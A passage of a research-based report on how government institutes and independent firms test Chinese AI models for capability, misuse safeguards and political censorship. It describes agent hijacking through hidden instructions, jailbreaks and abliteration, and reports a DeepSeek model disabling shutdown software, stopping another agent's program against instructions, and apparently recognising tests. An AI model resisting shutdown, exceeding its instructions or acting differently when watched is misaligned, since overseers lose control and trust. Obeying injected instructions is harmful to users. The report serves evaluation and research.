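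Still, several companies took new steps in 2026. Inferential Gap (2026) wrote in August that Z.ai had made two of the most significant moves on frontier safety by any Chinese developer in just over a month. In October, the newsletter writers Wagner and Lindblad (2026) reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot was limiting offensive cyber uses of its model, Kimi. By December, Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) was arguing that China's AI industry could no longer so easily treat safety as a minor concern.

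Most of these steps came too late to have much effect on a review that ended on 15 September. They also change how companies organise their work or restrict their products, which a company can do without publishing any test results. Outsiders will be able to judge the steps better when the same companies release their next flagship models. If Z.ai publishes results for biological risks and loss of control as well as cyber skills with its next model, its 2026 release will look like the start of a regular practice. If it publishes none, outsiders will be able to infer more from the omission than they could before GLM-5.3, because Z.ai has now shown that it can publish such results.

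## Tests of downloadable Chinese models by government institutes and independent firms

Outsiders can download many Chinese models and test them without waiting for the developers to publish safety results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has done this repeatedly since 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. UK AISI, several private firms and two Chinese organisations have also tested Chinese models.

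### Running a model without its developer

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI copied the weights of Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. It sent no questions to the developers' own servers, so the developers could not watch or influence the tests. CAISI needed no permission from China, and any laboratory with enough chips can repeat the work on the same weights.

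A model can look weaker than it is if the tester sets it up badly. To check its setup, CAISI repeated two tests, one on graduate-level science and one on mathematics, and reproduced the scores Z.ai had published. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed form, with 8 bits per weight instead of 16, because Z.ai appears to give its customers that version.

### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

CAISI's first report, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers.

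According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best US model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every benchmark. Its lead was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where it solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1. Scores that CAISI published later show that "over 20%" covers gaps of very different sizes. On a test of repairing real software, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%, a gap of 12 percentage points, which means Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 solved 73.5% and V3.1 solved 40.0%, so GPT-5 solved 84% more.

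CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in the emails or documents that an AI agent reads while it works. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. The ratio alone does not show how often the instructions were followed, since 12 times could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

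With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the US models complied with 8%.

In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released the month before. CAISI compared the model with GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss and the three DeepSeek models on eight capability benchmarks, and also measured political censorship. It judged Kimi the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

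Kimi scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, compared with 36.7% for DeepSeek's V3.1, which many people would call a large improvement. Both scored 40.0% on Cybench. Kimi scored 93.1% on one mathematics test, slightly above GPT-5. CAISI published no hijacking or jailbreak results for Kimi, so outsiders could not tell from the report whether it shared DeepSeek's weaknesses.

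### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. It used nine benchmarks in five subjects and again left out hijacking and jailbreaks. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language (private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2: abstract puzzles (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
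| CTF-Archive-Diamond: hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| FrontierScience: olympiad-level science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond: graduate-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025: school competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| CAISI's overall ability score | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then roughly two months old. CAISI found its performance closer to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

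The two sets of results differ because the testers chose different tasks. V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 on most of the public science and mathematics questions, but scored well below it on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose questions are not public. If a developer trains a model on public questions, either deliberately or because they appear in text collected from the internet, the model's score exaggerates its ability.

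This cannot be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking challenges, which are public. The model may be weaker at long tasks that require tools. The hacking score is less certain than the others, because CAISI ran only some of the challenges and estimated its results on the rest.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. In a report on 8 July, CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall ability similar to GPT-5.2's. The best closed US models were far ahead. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks on the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%.

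Z.ai had published no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber capability, hijacking or safeguards. CAISI tested all three and got mixed results.

CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 with 31 publicly known attacks hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and none worked. It then used software that keeps generating new attacks for a particular model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of these attacks than other open-weight models, but fewer than closed US models.

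**Cyber misuse.** GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve building an attack without a stated malicious purpose. An attacker could therefore avoid refusals by leaving out the purpose.

In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than US ones. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave wrong instructions would do as badly as one that gave dangerous ones.

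When CAISI compared safeguards, it tested the US models with the filters that their developers run on their servers, and GLM-5.2 without any added filter. This is a fair way to judge which model is easier to misuse, since a person who downloads GLM-5.2 gets no filter with it, but it is a poor guide to which developer trained its model more carefully.

The results also understate how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. CAISI describes its figures as a lower bound because it did not test versions with refusals removed, for example by "abliteration", which alters the model's weights to suppress them.

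### How CAISI turns scores into months

CAISI combines its benchmark results with item response theory, which researchers developed to estimate students' ability from exams with questions of varying difficulty. In a common form of the theory, the chance that a model solves a task is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of completing the task. One unit above the difficulty, its chance is 73% if a is 1 and 88% if a is 2. One unit below, its chance is 27% if a is 1 and 12% if a is 2.

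CAISI uses a version in which a is 1 for every task, because this is simpler and predicts results well. The drawback is that a task on which success depends largely on luck counts as much as one that separates models cleanly.

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the successes and failures of all the models. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. On a task that V4 Pro, at 800 points, has an even chance of solving:

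- Opus 4.6 is 199 points higher, so its odds are 10^(199/400) ≈ 3.1 to 1, a 76% chance.
- GPT-5.5 is 460 points higher, so its odds are 10^(460/400) ≈ 14 to 1, a 93% chance.

CAISI measured the gap in time by plotting ability against release date and finding when US models reached V4 Pro's level. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, performed similarly, so V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The trend lines CAISI fitted through each country's leading models were also roughly eight months apart.

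The margin of error on V4 Pro's score makes little difference to this result. If GPT-5 scored about 800 points, the US frontier gained 460 points in a little over eight months, or roughly 55 a month. The 28-point margin therefore equals about half a month of progress. The choice of tests matters far more, since the tests DeepSeek selected implied a lag of two months.

The estimated lag also depends on how the domains are weighted. CAISI gives equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, but a chemist and a network defender might reasonably weight them differently.

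### Why other estimates of the lag differ

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), which covers only cyber skills, estimates that leading open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The institute gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer exercises in simulated company networks. It then looked for closed models with similar results and counted the months between their releases.

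The figure of 4 to 7 months is for GLM-5.2, a newer model than V4 Pro. Several testers have measured GLM-5.2, so comparing their results for this one model can show how much the method matters.

| Measure of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, a general measure | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, cyber skills | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | About 4 months |
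| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The 3.4-month figure comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a calculation with published code. CAISI and UK AISI agree closely on short cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 falls further behind in the simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a plan over many steps. UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks and can't tell whether a model stalls for lack of hacking skill or lack of persistence.

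Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It had earlier estimated three months. Both figures are averages over several releases and cover open models in general, though Chinese models are among the strongest of these.

The measured lag also depends on how scores are converted into dates. Epoch AI scored Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, at 151.6. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. Counting back to GPT-5, which is slightly closer in score, gives a lag of eight months. Counting back to Gemini 3 Pro, which scored higher than Kimi, gives five. Linear interpolation between the two gives about seven. The yaroslavvb calculation counts back to the first closed model that equalled or passed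 the open one, which tends to produce short lags.

The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, which would place it anywhere from below GPT-5 to above GPT-5.5. The gap with US models is probably less uncertain than this range implies, because the ranges for US models are also wide and stretch upwards in the same way, which suggests that the errors are partly shared.

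Private questions account for some of the remaining difference. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half. It also finds that private tests may overstate it, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, and a badly configured server can make a model perform worse. CAISI avoided this problem by running the models itself.

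Measuring the lag against an older model also leaves out later progress at the frontier. UK AISI observed some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 had matched a model from before those jumps, so its four-month lag did not imply that open models would match Mythos Preview four months after its release. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind on cyber skills. By late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* was reporting estimates that the general lag could grow to nine months, as US companies made distillation harder and Chinese developers lost access to rented chips.

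UK AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to repair software with the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A government planning on that basis should use the shorter estimates of the lag in cyber skills, because finishing early is safer.

#### What the same money buys

Comparing models attempt by attempt also leaves out their prices. UK AISI calculated that one full attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro.

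Extra attempts help only if failure is partly due to chance. If V4 Pro stalls at the same step every time, 70 attempts will get no further than one. But if a model sometimes succeeds, a low price can make up for a low success rate because the same budget covers more attempts.

### Cyber tests of newer models

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says they could run only a selection of tests because of how Kimi K3 was made available. The model's overall cyber score is therefore based on one benchmark and has a wider margin of error than other models' scores.

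Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Its safeguards never stopped it from attempting this work.

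An attack on a simulated company network had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. However, a single success is weak evidence for that rate, and the simulated network had no defenders. A real company would have defenders who might notice the failed attempts.

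*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private firm Irregular, reports a similar pattern. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which solved none of the challenges in one set, but neither model completed a verified attack in a harder set.

Chinese models led in a different private test, which the Israeli firm A Security ran in November 2026. The firm used each of seven models to run its own attack software against web applications with planted flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%, and the other closed models, from OpenAI and xAI, found fewer.

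These results conflict less than they seem to. Each test environment had 14 flaws, so the difference between 93% and 86% is one flaw per environment. A Security's software also did much of the planning that a model has to do alone in UK AISI's networks, and the comparison included no Anthropic model. The test is good evidence that cheap Chinese models can find common web flaws when an experienced firm builds a system around them, but it provides little evidence about whether they can plan and carry out a long attack.

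### Chinese testers: Fangcun and Concordia AI

In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published an assessment of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. The assessment used 34 tests to check whether an agent built on the model would exceed its instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people.

In tests where Fangcun warned the model that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software 39% of the time, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it did so in 2% of tests. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free memory, although its instructions forbade it to interfere. The model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including one involving blackmail.

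A business can use the difference between 39% and 2% by adding the instruction to its own systems. Relying on the instruction alone would be unwise, because the model did not follow a similar one about the other agent's program.

DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, free computing or special access, but Fangcun still has its own interests. Its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told the state-run Global Times that a growing industry needs more third-party organisations, which would mean more demand for companies like his. He also said the assessment did not mean Fangcun had found problems specific to DeepSeek, and presented the problems it did find as common to large models. A Beijing company has good reason to be tactful about a leading Chinese developer, so the 39% figure, which embarrasses DeepSeek, is more persuasive than the praise.

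Li argued that open weights allow closer outside scrutiny than closed models do, but Fangcun tested this model through DeepSeek's public API, so DeepSeek could in principle have seen the questions or filtered the answers. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) lists V4.1 Flash-1017 among the open releases, so others can remove that doubt by running the model themselves, though they would need to write their own tests or obtain Fangcun's.

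Concordia AI, the Beijing research group headed by Brian Tse, has a closer relationship with DeepSeek, which commissioned it to assess a version of V4 Pro. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the group designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, DeepSeek could not revise or veto them, and the two agreed in advance on a payment that did not depend on the outcome.

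These terms remove the most obvious ways for a client to influence a report. Concordia AI still has some incentive to be lenient, because it also sells advice on AI safety and may want DeepSeek as a client again. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, reports that the assessment found improvements but also that users could get around the safeguards. DeepSeek, which had previously published few safety results, paid for this outside test on loss of control and let the tester publish unfavorable findings.

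Concordia AI also monitors the risks of frontier models on a separate website. Regular monitoring of many developers' models would be harder for any one client to influence, if Concordia AI itself chose the models and tests.

### CAISI's ties to the US government

CAISI works for a government that is competing with China in AI. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its current name in June 2025, according to NIST. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST describes it as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI.

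When NIST published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees the agency, said it showed that American AI "dominates" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A critic can reasonably ask whether NIST would publish a result that contradicted him.

CAISI has published results that favour Chinese models. In May 2026 it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable US model, on five of seven benchmarks, although in September 2025 it had found that a comparable US model cost 35% less on average than V3.1. It also praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking in its report on that model. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing how V4 Pro performed, which would have prevented it from picking the ones that made the model look worst.

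V4 Pro's weights and many of the benchmarks are public, so nobody has to trust CAISI's motives. A laboratory in China, or in a country with no stake in the competition, can download the model and check its scores in mathematics and science.

Critics cannot check all of CAISI's results, because PortBench, the hijacking tests and the safeguard questions are private. CAISI has good reasons for this, since developers could train on a published PortBench, and the safeguard questions could show a bioweapon maker what to ask. But PortBench is one of the tests on which V4 Pro did worst, so critics cannot reproduce an important part of the eight-month figure.

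CAISI could let a neutral organisation run its private tests confidentially. In the meantime, other private benchmarks give its results some support. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with a completely separate set of private ones, and the private ones also put open models further behind than the public ones did. Qian notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently found Chinese models behind US ones. UK AISI's agreement is somewhat weaker evidence, because Britain is a US ally and the two institutes work together.

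CAISI's wording is more open to dispute than its scores, as when it describes the improvement in Kimi K2 Thinking as "modest". A reader who suspects bias can rely on the tables instead of these descriptions.

### What tests of published weights miss

Testers can download only the models that developers release. A company may use a stronger model internally, and some of the best Chinese models are closed. In November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max Preview without disclosing its size, benchmark scores or any plan to publish the weights, according to OhmyNews. Customers can use it only through a monthly subscription. Future access is also uncertain because China's commerce ministry has proposed an approval system for sharing frontier models abroad.

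A downloaded model may behave differently from the version on the developer's website. CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services could give different results, especially for safeguards. Its figures describe the risk from someone who runs the model privately, so parents or employers whose children or staff use a Chinese chatbot need a test of the live service.

The weights also reveal little about how the developer made the model, including whether it used distillation.

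A model may score low because the tester did little to improve its performance. For mathematics, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without it. UK AISI did not look for such improvements and thinks it therefore slightly underestimated the open models. A determined attacker could spend months adapting a model to one purpose, so a government should treat published capability scores as a minimum.

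The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report in November that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that standard evaluations may not detect. A backdoor is an extreme case, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger will probably see nothing wrong. Tests of US models have the same weakness, and testers usually can't examine those models' weights.

A related problem is that models may recognise tests. Fangcun cautioned that V4.1 Flash often seemed to detect that it was being evaluated. If it behaved better for that reason, the tests would understate how often it disables shutdown software in real use. They could also overstate it, because a model that treats a scenario as a game may do things it would not do in a real office.

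Repeating the same test will not resolve this, since the model may recognise it every time. Testers can make the scenarios more realistic, or use the weights to look for internal signs that the model is treating a conversation as a test. Fangcun could not look for these signs through an API, but anyone who downloads V4.1 Flash can try.

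## Political censorship inside Chinese models and what it does to safety tests

Many Chinese developers train their models to follow the state's political limits, so those limits remain when testers download the weights. Safety tests mostly count what a model answers and refuses, so political training can distort their results even when the test is unrelated to politics.

### Where the censorship happens

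Some of the political censorship in Chinese models happens before training begins, because censors have removed a great deal of text from the Chinese-language internet. A model trained on what remains may be less likely to reflect the views that censors routinely remove, an effect that Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) call "censorship bias" in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*.

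The state also adds its own text. Waight, Yang and their colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 further on news scripted by the Chinese state. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that after only 6,400 examples, the model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

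During post-training, a developer can teach a model to refuse political questions or to recite the official position. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek's R1 about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement. R1 replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times and that the Communist Party would achieve reunification.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) calls an open refusal "hard censorship" and the silent omission of a viewpoint "soft censorship". Users can miss an omission more easily than a refusal.

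Developers can also run a filter on their servers that blocks a question before the model receives it or an answer before the user can read it. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied this kind of blocking in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026). In their conference slides, they suggest that companies use it because trained refusals are not necessarily reliable enough for strict information controls.

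### How testers can find the cause

A tester can narrow down the cause by putting the same question several times to the downloaded weights and to the developer's API and app.

| What the tester observes | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The downloaded model answers, but the API or app does not | A filter on the developer's servers |
| The downloaded model refuses or recites the official position | Training, because no server filter is running |
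| The downloaded model gives a fact on some attempts and denies it on others | Training to suppress the fact, because the model must have learned it |
| The model never gives the fact, whatever the tester tries | Missing training data, a model too small to have learned it, or very thorough suppression |

Traffic between the app and the server is further evidence that a separate filter blocks some answers after the model has generated them. Lantern, which develops anti-censorship software, has published extracts from a study by Ablove and colleagues of the chatbots of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, Doubao and Baidu. According to Lantern, all five services sent part or all of an answer to the user's computer even when they then blocked it.

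Question filters are also more consistent than answer filters. Four of the services blocked exactly the same questions in all five rounds of testing, as a fixed list of forbidden terms would. But according to Lantern, only 29 of the 349 questions that led to a blocked answer did so in every round. A model words its answer differently each time, so an answer filter will catch some versions and miss others.

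The same filters applied to foreign users. Lantern reports that the researchers tested the services from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025 and found no difference in blocking. A tester abroad who uses the app is therefore subject to the rules meant for China, and may wrongly attribute the app's refusals to the model.

Comparing a model's answers in Chinese and English is less conclusive. A model that censors more in Chinese may have learned from censored Chinese text, or its developer may have done most of the political training in Chinese.

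### How much Chinese models censor

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, *PNAS Nexus*, 2026) is the broadest comparison. Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five US models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events censored on Chinese social media. For nearly every model, they repeated the full set in 100 separate conversations.

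When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the US models refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

Some answers were entirely wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the US models. The lowest Chinese rate, about 8%, fell within the US range, so this measure separates the two groups less clearly than refusals do. Wrong answers can also result from a lack of knowledge rather than censorship.

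Most of these models date from 2023, and only DeepSeek and GPT-4o are from 2025, so the study is a poor guide to the models companies sell now.

#### Official answers and refusals in R1

Naseh and colleagues studied R1 in more detail. They took topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, collected questions about them from Reddit and Twitter, and had a language model write others. They discarded any question that one of three US models flagged as harmful, and kept the 10,030 that R1 censored.

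The researchers selected those 10,030 questions for being censored, so how often R1 censors has to be measured on a second set, which had 30 new questions in each of 96 categories. R1 censored all 30 questions in 66 of the categories.

R1 gave a standard answer favourable to China in 97.3% of the 10,030 cases and openly refused in the other 2.7%. A tester who counted only refusals would have found about 270 cases and missed the other 9,760.

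#### Reasoning that never reaches the answer

Researchers can also compare R1's written reasoning with its final answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, sent 646 prompts in Chinese to R1 through DeepSeek's API. Each prompt asked R1 to comment on a subject that Chinese censors had suppressed. Only 12 prompts got no answer. For another 72 (11%), the reasoning contained words from the prompt but the final answer contained none of them.

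Researchers also gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek's V3 and compared V3's answers with R1's own. The words missing from R1's answers included "transparency", "objective" and "government". Some of these differences may be stylistic, since V3 is a different model. V3 also censors some subjects itself.

Qiu and colleagues used a small control group of 20 uncontroversial subjects and found no answer that dropped the topic. But even if R1 dropped the topic from 11% of all its answers, sensitive or not, a group of 20 would contain no such case about one time in ten (0.89^20 ≈ 0.10). Better evidence that R1 treats sensitive subjects differently comes from a statistical test, which found that answers on those subjects kept significantly fewer of the prompt's words.

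The 12 unanswered prompts make R1 look much more open than Naseh and colleagues found it. The gap is better explained by what each group counted. Naseh and colleagues included official answers, while the 12 cases are only errors and blank replies. Qiu and colleagues mistakenly suggest that the earlier study had used smaller, more strictly moderated versions of R1. Naseh and colleagues mainly tested the full model, and the smaller versions censored fewer than 0.3% of the same questions.

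The studies also differ on whether R1 gives its reasoning when it censors an answer. Naseh and colleagues found that it usually didn't, while Qiu and colleagues nearly always received some. Testers therefore can't count on having reasoning to check for concealment.

### Changing only the country in a request

A high refusal rate could mean that a model is cautious about everything. To separate political control from general caution, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They set each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government.

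| Setting of the request | Refused by four Chinese models | Refused by four US models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

General caution cannot explain a difference of 62 percentage points between otherwise identical requests. For example, Kimi supplied a plan when the researchers asked for help with a petition in a Canadian city, but declined when they changed the cities to Chinese ones.

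The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests to organise other people, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. Even when the requests supported the government, the models refused 54% of those to organise others and 24% of those that only expressed an opinion. This resembles earlier findings that censors of Chinese social media have concentrated on posts that could lead people to act together and have allowed much criticism of the government.

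However, the models were cruder than those censors. They refused 42% of requests that merely criticised a government, although three of the four could usually recognise, when asked, that such a request did not involve organising. Developers may have made the models refuse so broadly because they expect officials to punish them for allowing too much but not for blocking too much.

#### Differences between languages

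In December 2025 CAISI published a different measure, the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agreed with. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its score in Chinese was about the same as that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. A model that declined every question would presumably score low, because CAISI measured agreement and not refusals.

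When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the gap in open refusals between requests about China and those about other places shrank by 42 points. But the models often avoided helping without openly refusing, for instance by referring the user to official channels. Such evasions made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English, which explains only part of the drop in the gap.

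Naseh and colleagues selected 10,030 questions that R1 censored in English, then tested them in other languages. R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The English rate is 100% by design, so it cannot fairly be compared with the other three. The drop from Chinese to Farsi is more informative. Assessors who test only in English may find little censorship in one Chinese model and a great deal in another, and neither result predicts what Chinese speakers will get.

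### Refusal rates as a measure of safety

Safety testers often report the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. The figure is misleading if the test also contains political questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has 100 of each:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Political questions refused | 90 | 5 |
| Hazardous requests refused | 50 | 90 |
| Overall refusal rate | 70% | 47.5% |

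Model A looks safer, even though it helps with five times as many hazardous requests. China's filing tests can mislead in the same way because they put questions about political and dangerous content in the same bank.

The opposite error is to count ordinary safeguards as censorship. Naseh and colleagues examined a public set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful, such as hacking methods, and merely mentioned China. Using this set to measure Chinese censorship would therefore count many refusals that most developers would want.

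Liu and colleagues tested whether Chinese models' extra refusals are specifically political. They matched 58 political requests with 58 other harmful ones of similar severity. The refusal gap between Chinese and US models was 18 points wider for the political requests, but with only eight models this could easily be chance. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four, about 17 gave a difference at least as large. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference disappeared.

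Frequent refusals are also poor evidence of strong safeguards. In preliminary results, an automated search for new wordings got the Chinese models to comply with 74.5% of the political requests they had at first refused in English. Of the ten models in the study, those that refused most often were no harder to get round than the others.

### Drawing out concealed knowledge

If a model gives a wrong answer about a dangerous subject, it may lack the knowledge, or its developer may have trained it to hide the knowledge. An assessor who asks a model about its own abilities faces the same uncertainty.

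Researchers usually test methods for extracting hidden knowledge on models they have trained to keep a secret. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, argue that such artificial secrets may be unusually easy to find. They used Chinese models instead, because commercial developers had already trained them to withhold political facts.

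The main experiments used two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 90 questions on 12 subjects, including the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The researchers chose questions that one of the models usually answered badly. They took more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1 mini's answers, checked them with a Google model, and counted how many the Qwen models mentioned or contradicted.

Three approaches worked best:

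- **Changing the format,** so that the model continued a piece of text instead of answering a chat message.
- **Adding examples,** so that the question followed a series of truthful answers on other subjects.
- **Retraining for honesty,** with material that had nothing to do with China.

Retraining raised the share of facts that the smaller model revealed from 26% to 73%, measured over ten attempts at each question. The retraining material contained none of these facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. The first two approaches also worked on three much larger models, including R1-0528, but no method removed every false answer.

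Some of these methods may work by disrupting the model's trained habits rather than by making it more honest. Retraining on ordinary chat also helped, and much of the benefit of the added examples came from having other conversations before the question. A method that works in the laboratory can also fail on a commercial model. One technique that had worked on models with artificial secrets made the Qwen models less truthful than direct questioning did.

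The researchers also tried to detect false answers without changing them. They showed a model its own answer as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. The Qwen models did this almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini. Asking them directly whether they had said anything false was less reliable, and the smaller model answered yes more often after true answers than after false ones. A third method, which uses the model's internal calculations to detect falsehood, took less computation and worked nearly as well for the smaller model, but it requires access to the weights.

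A model trained on both state media and foreign reporting might repeat either version depending on how a question is worded, so occasional correct answers do not quite prove that its developer trained it to hide the truth. But the Qwen models could also identify their own false answers, which fits deliberate suppression better than confusion between two versions.

Safety assessors can use the same methods to look for dangerous knowledge, but the results are less certain. Casademunt and colleagues could tell when a method had worked because the facts about Tiananmen are public. An assessor looking for an unknown ability has no known answers to check against, and a failed search would not prove that the ability is absent.

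### Insecure code and political words

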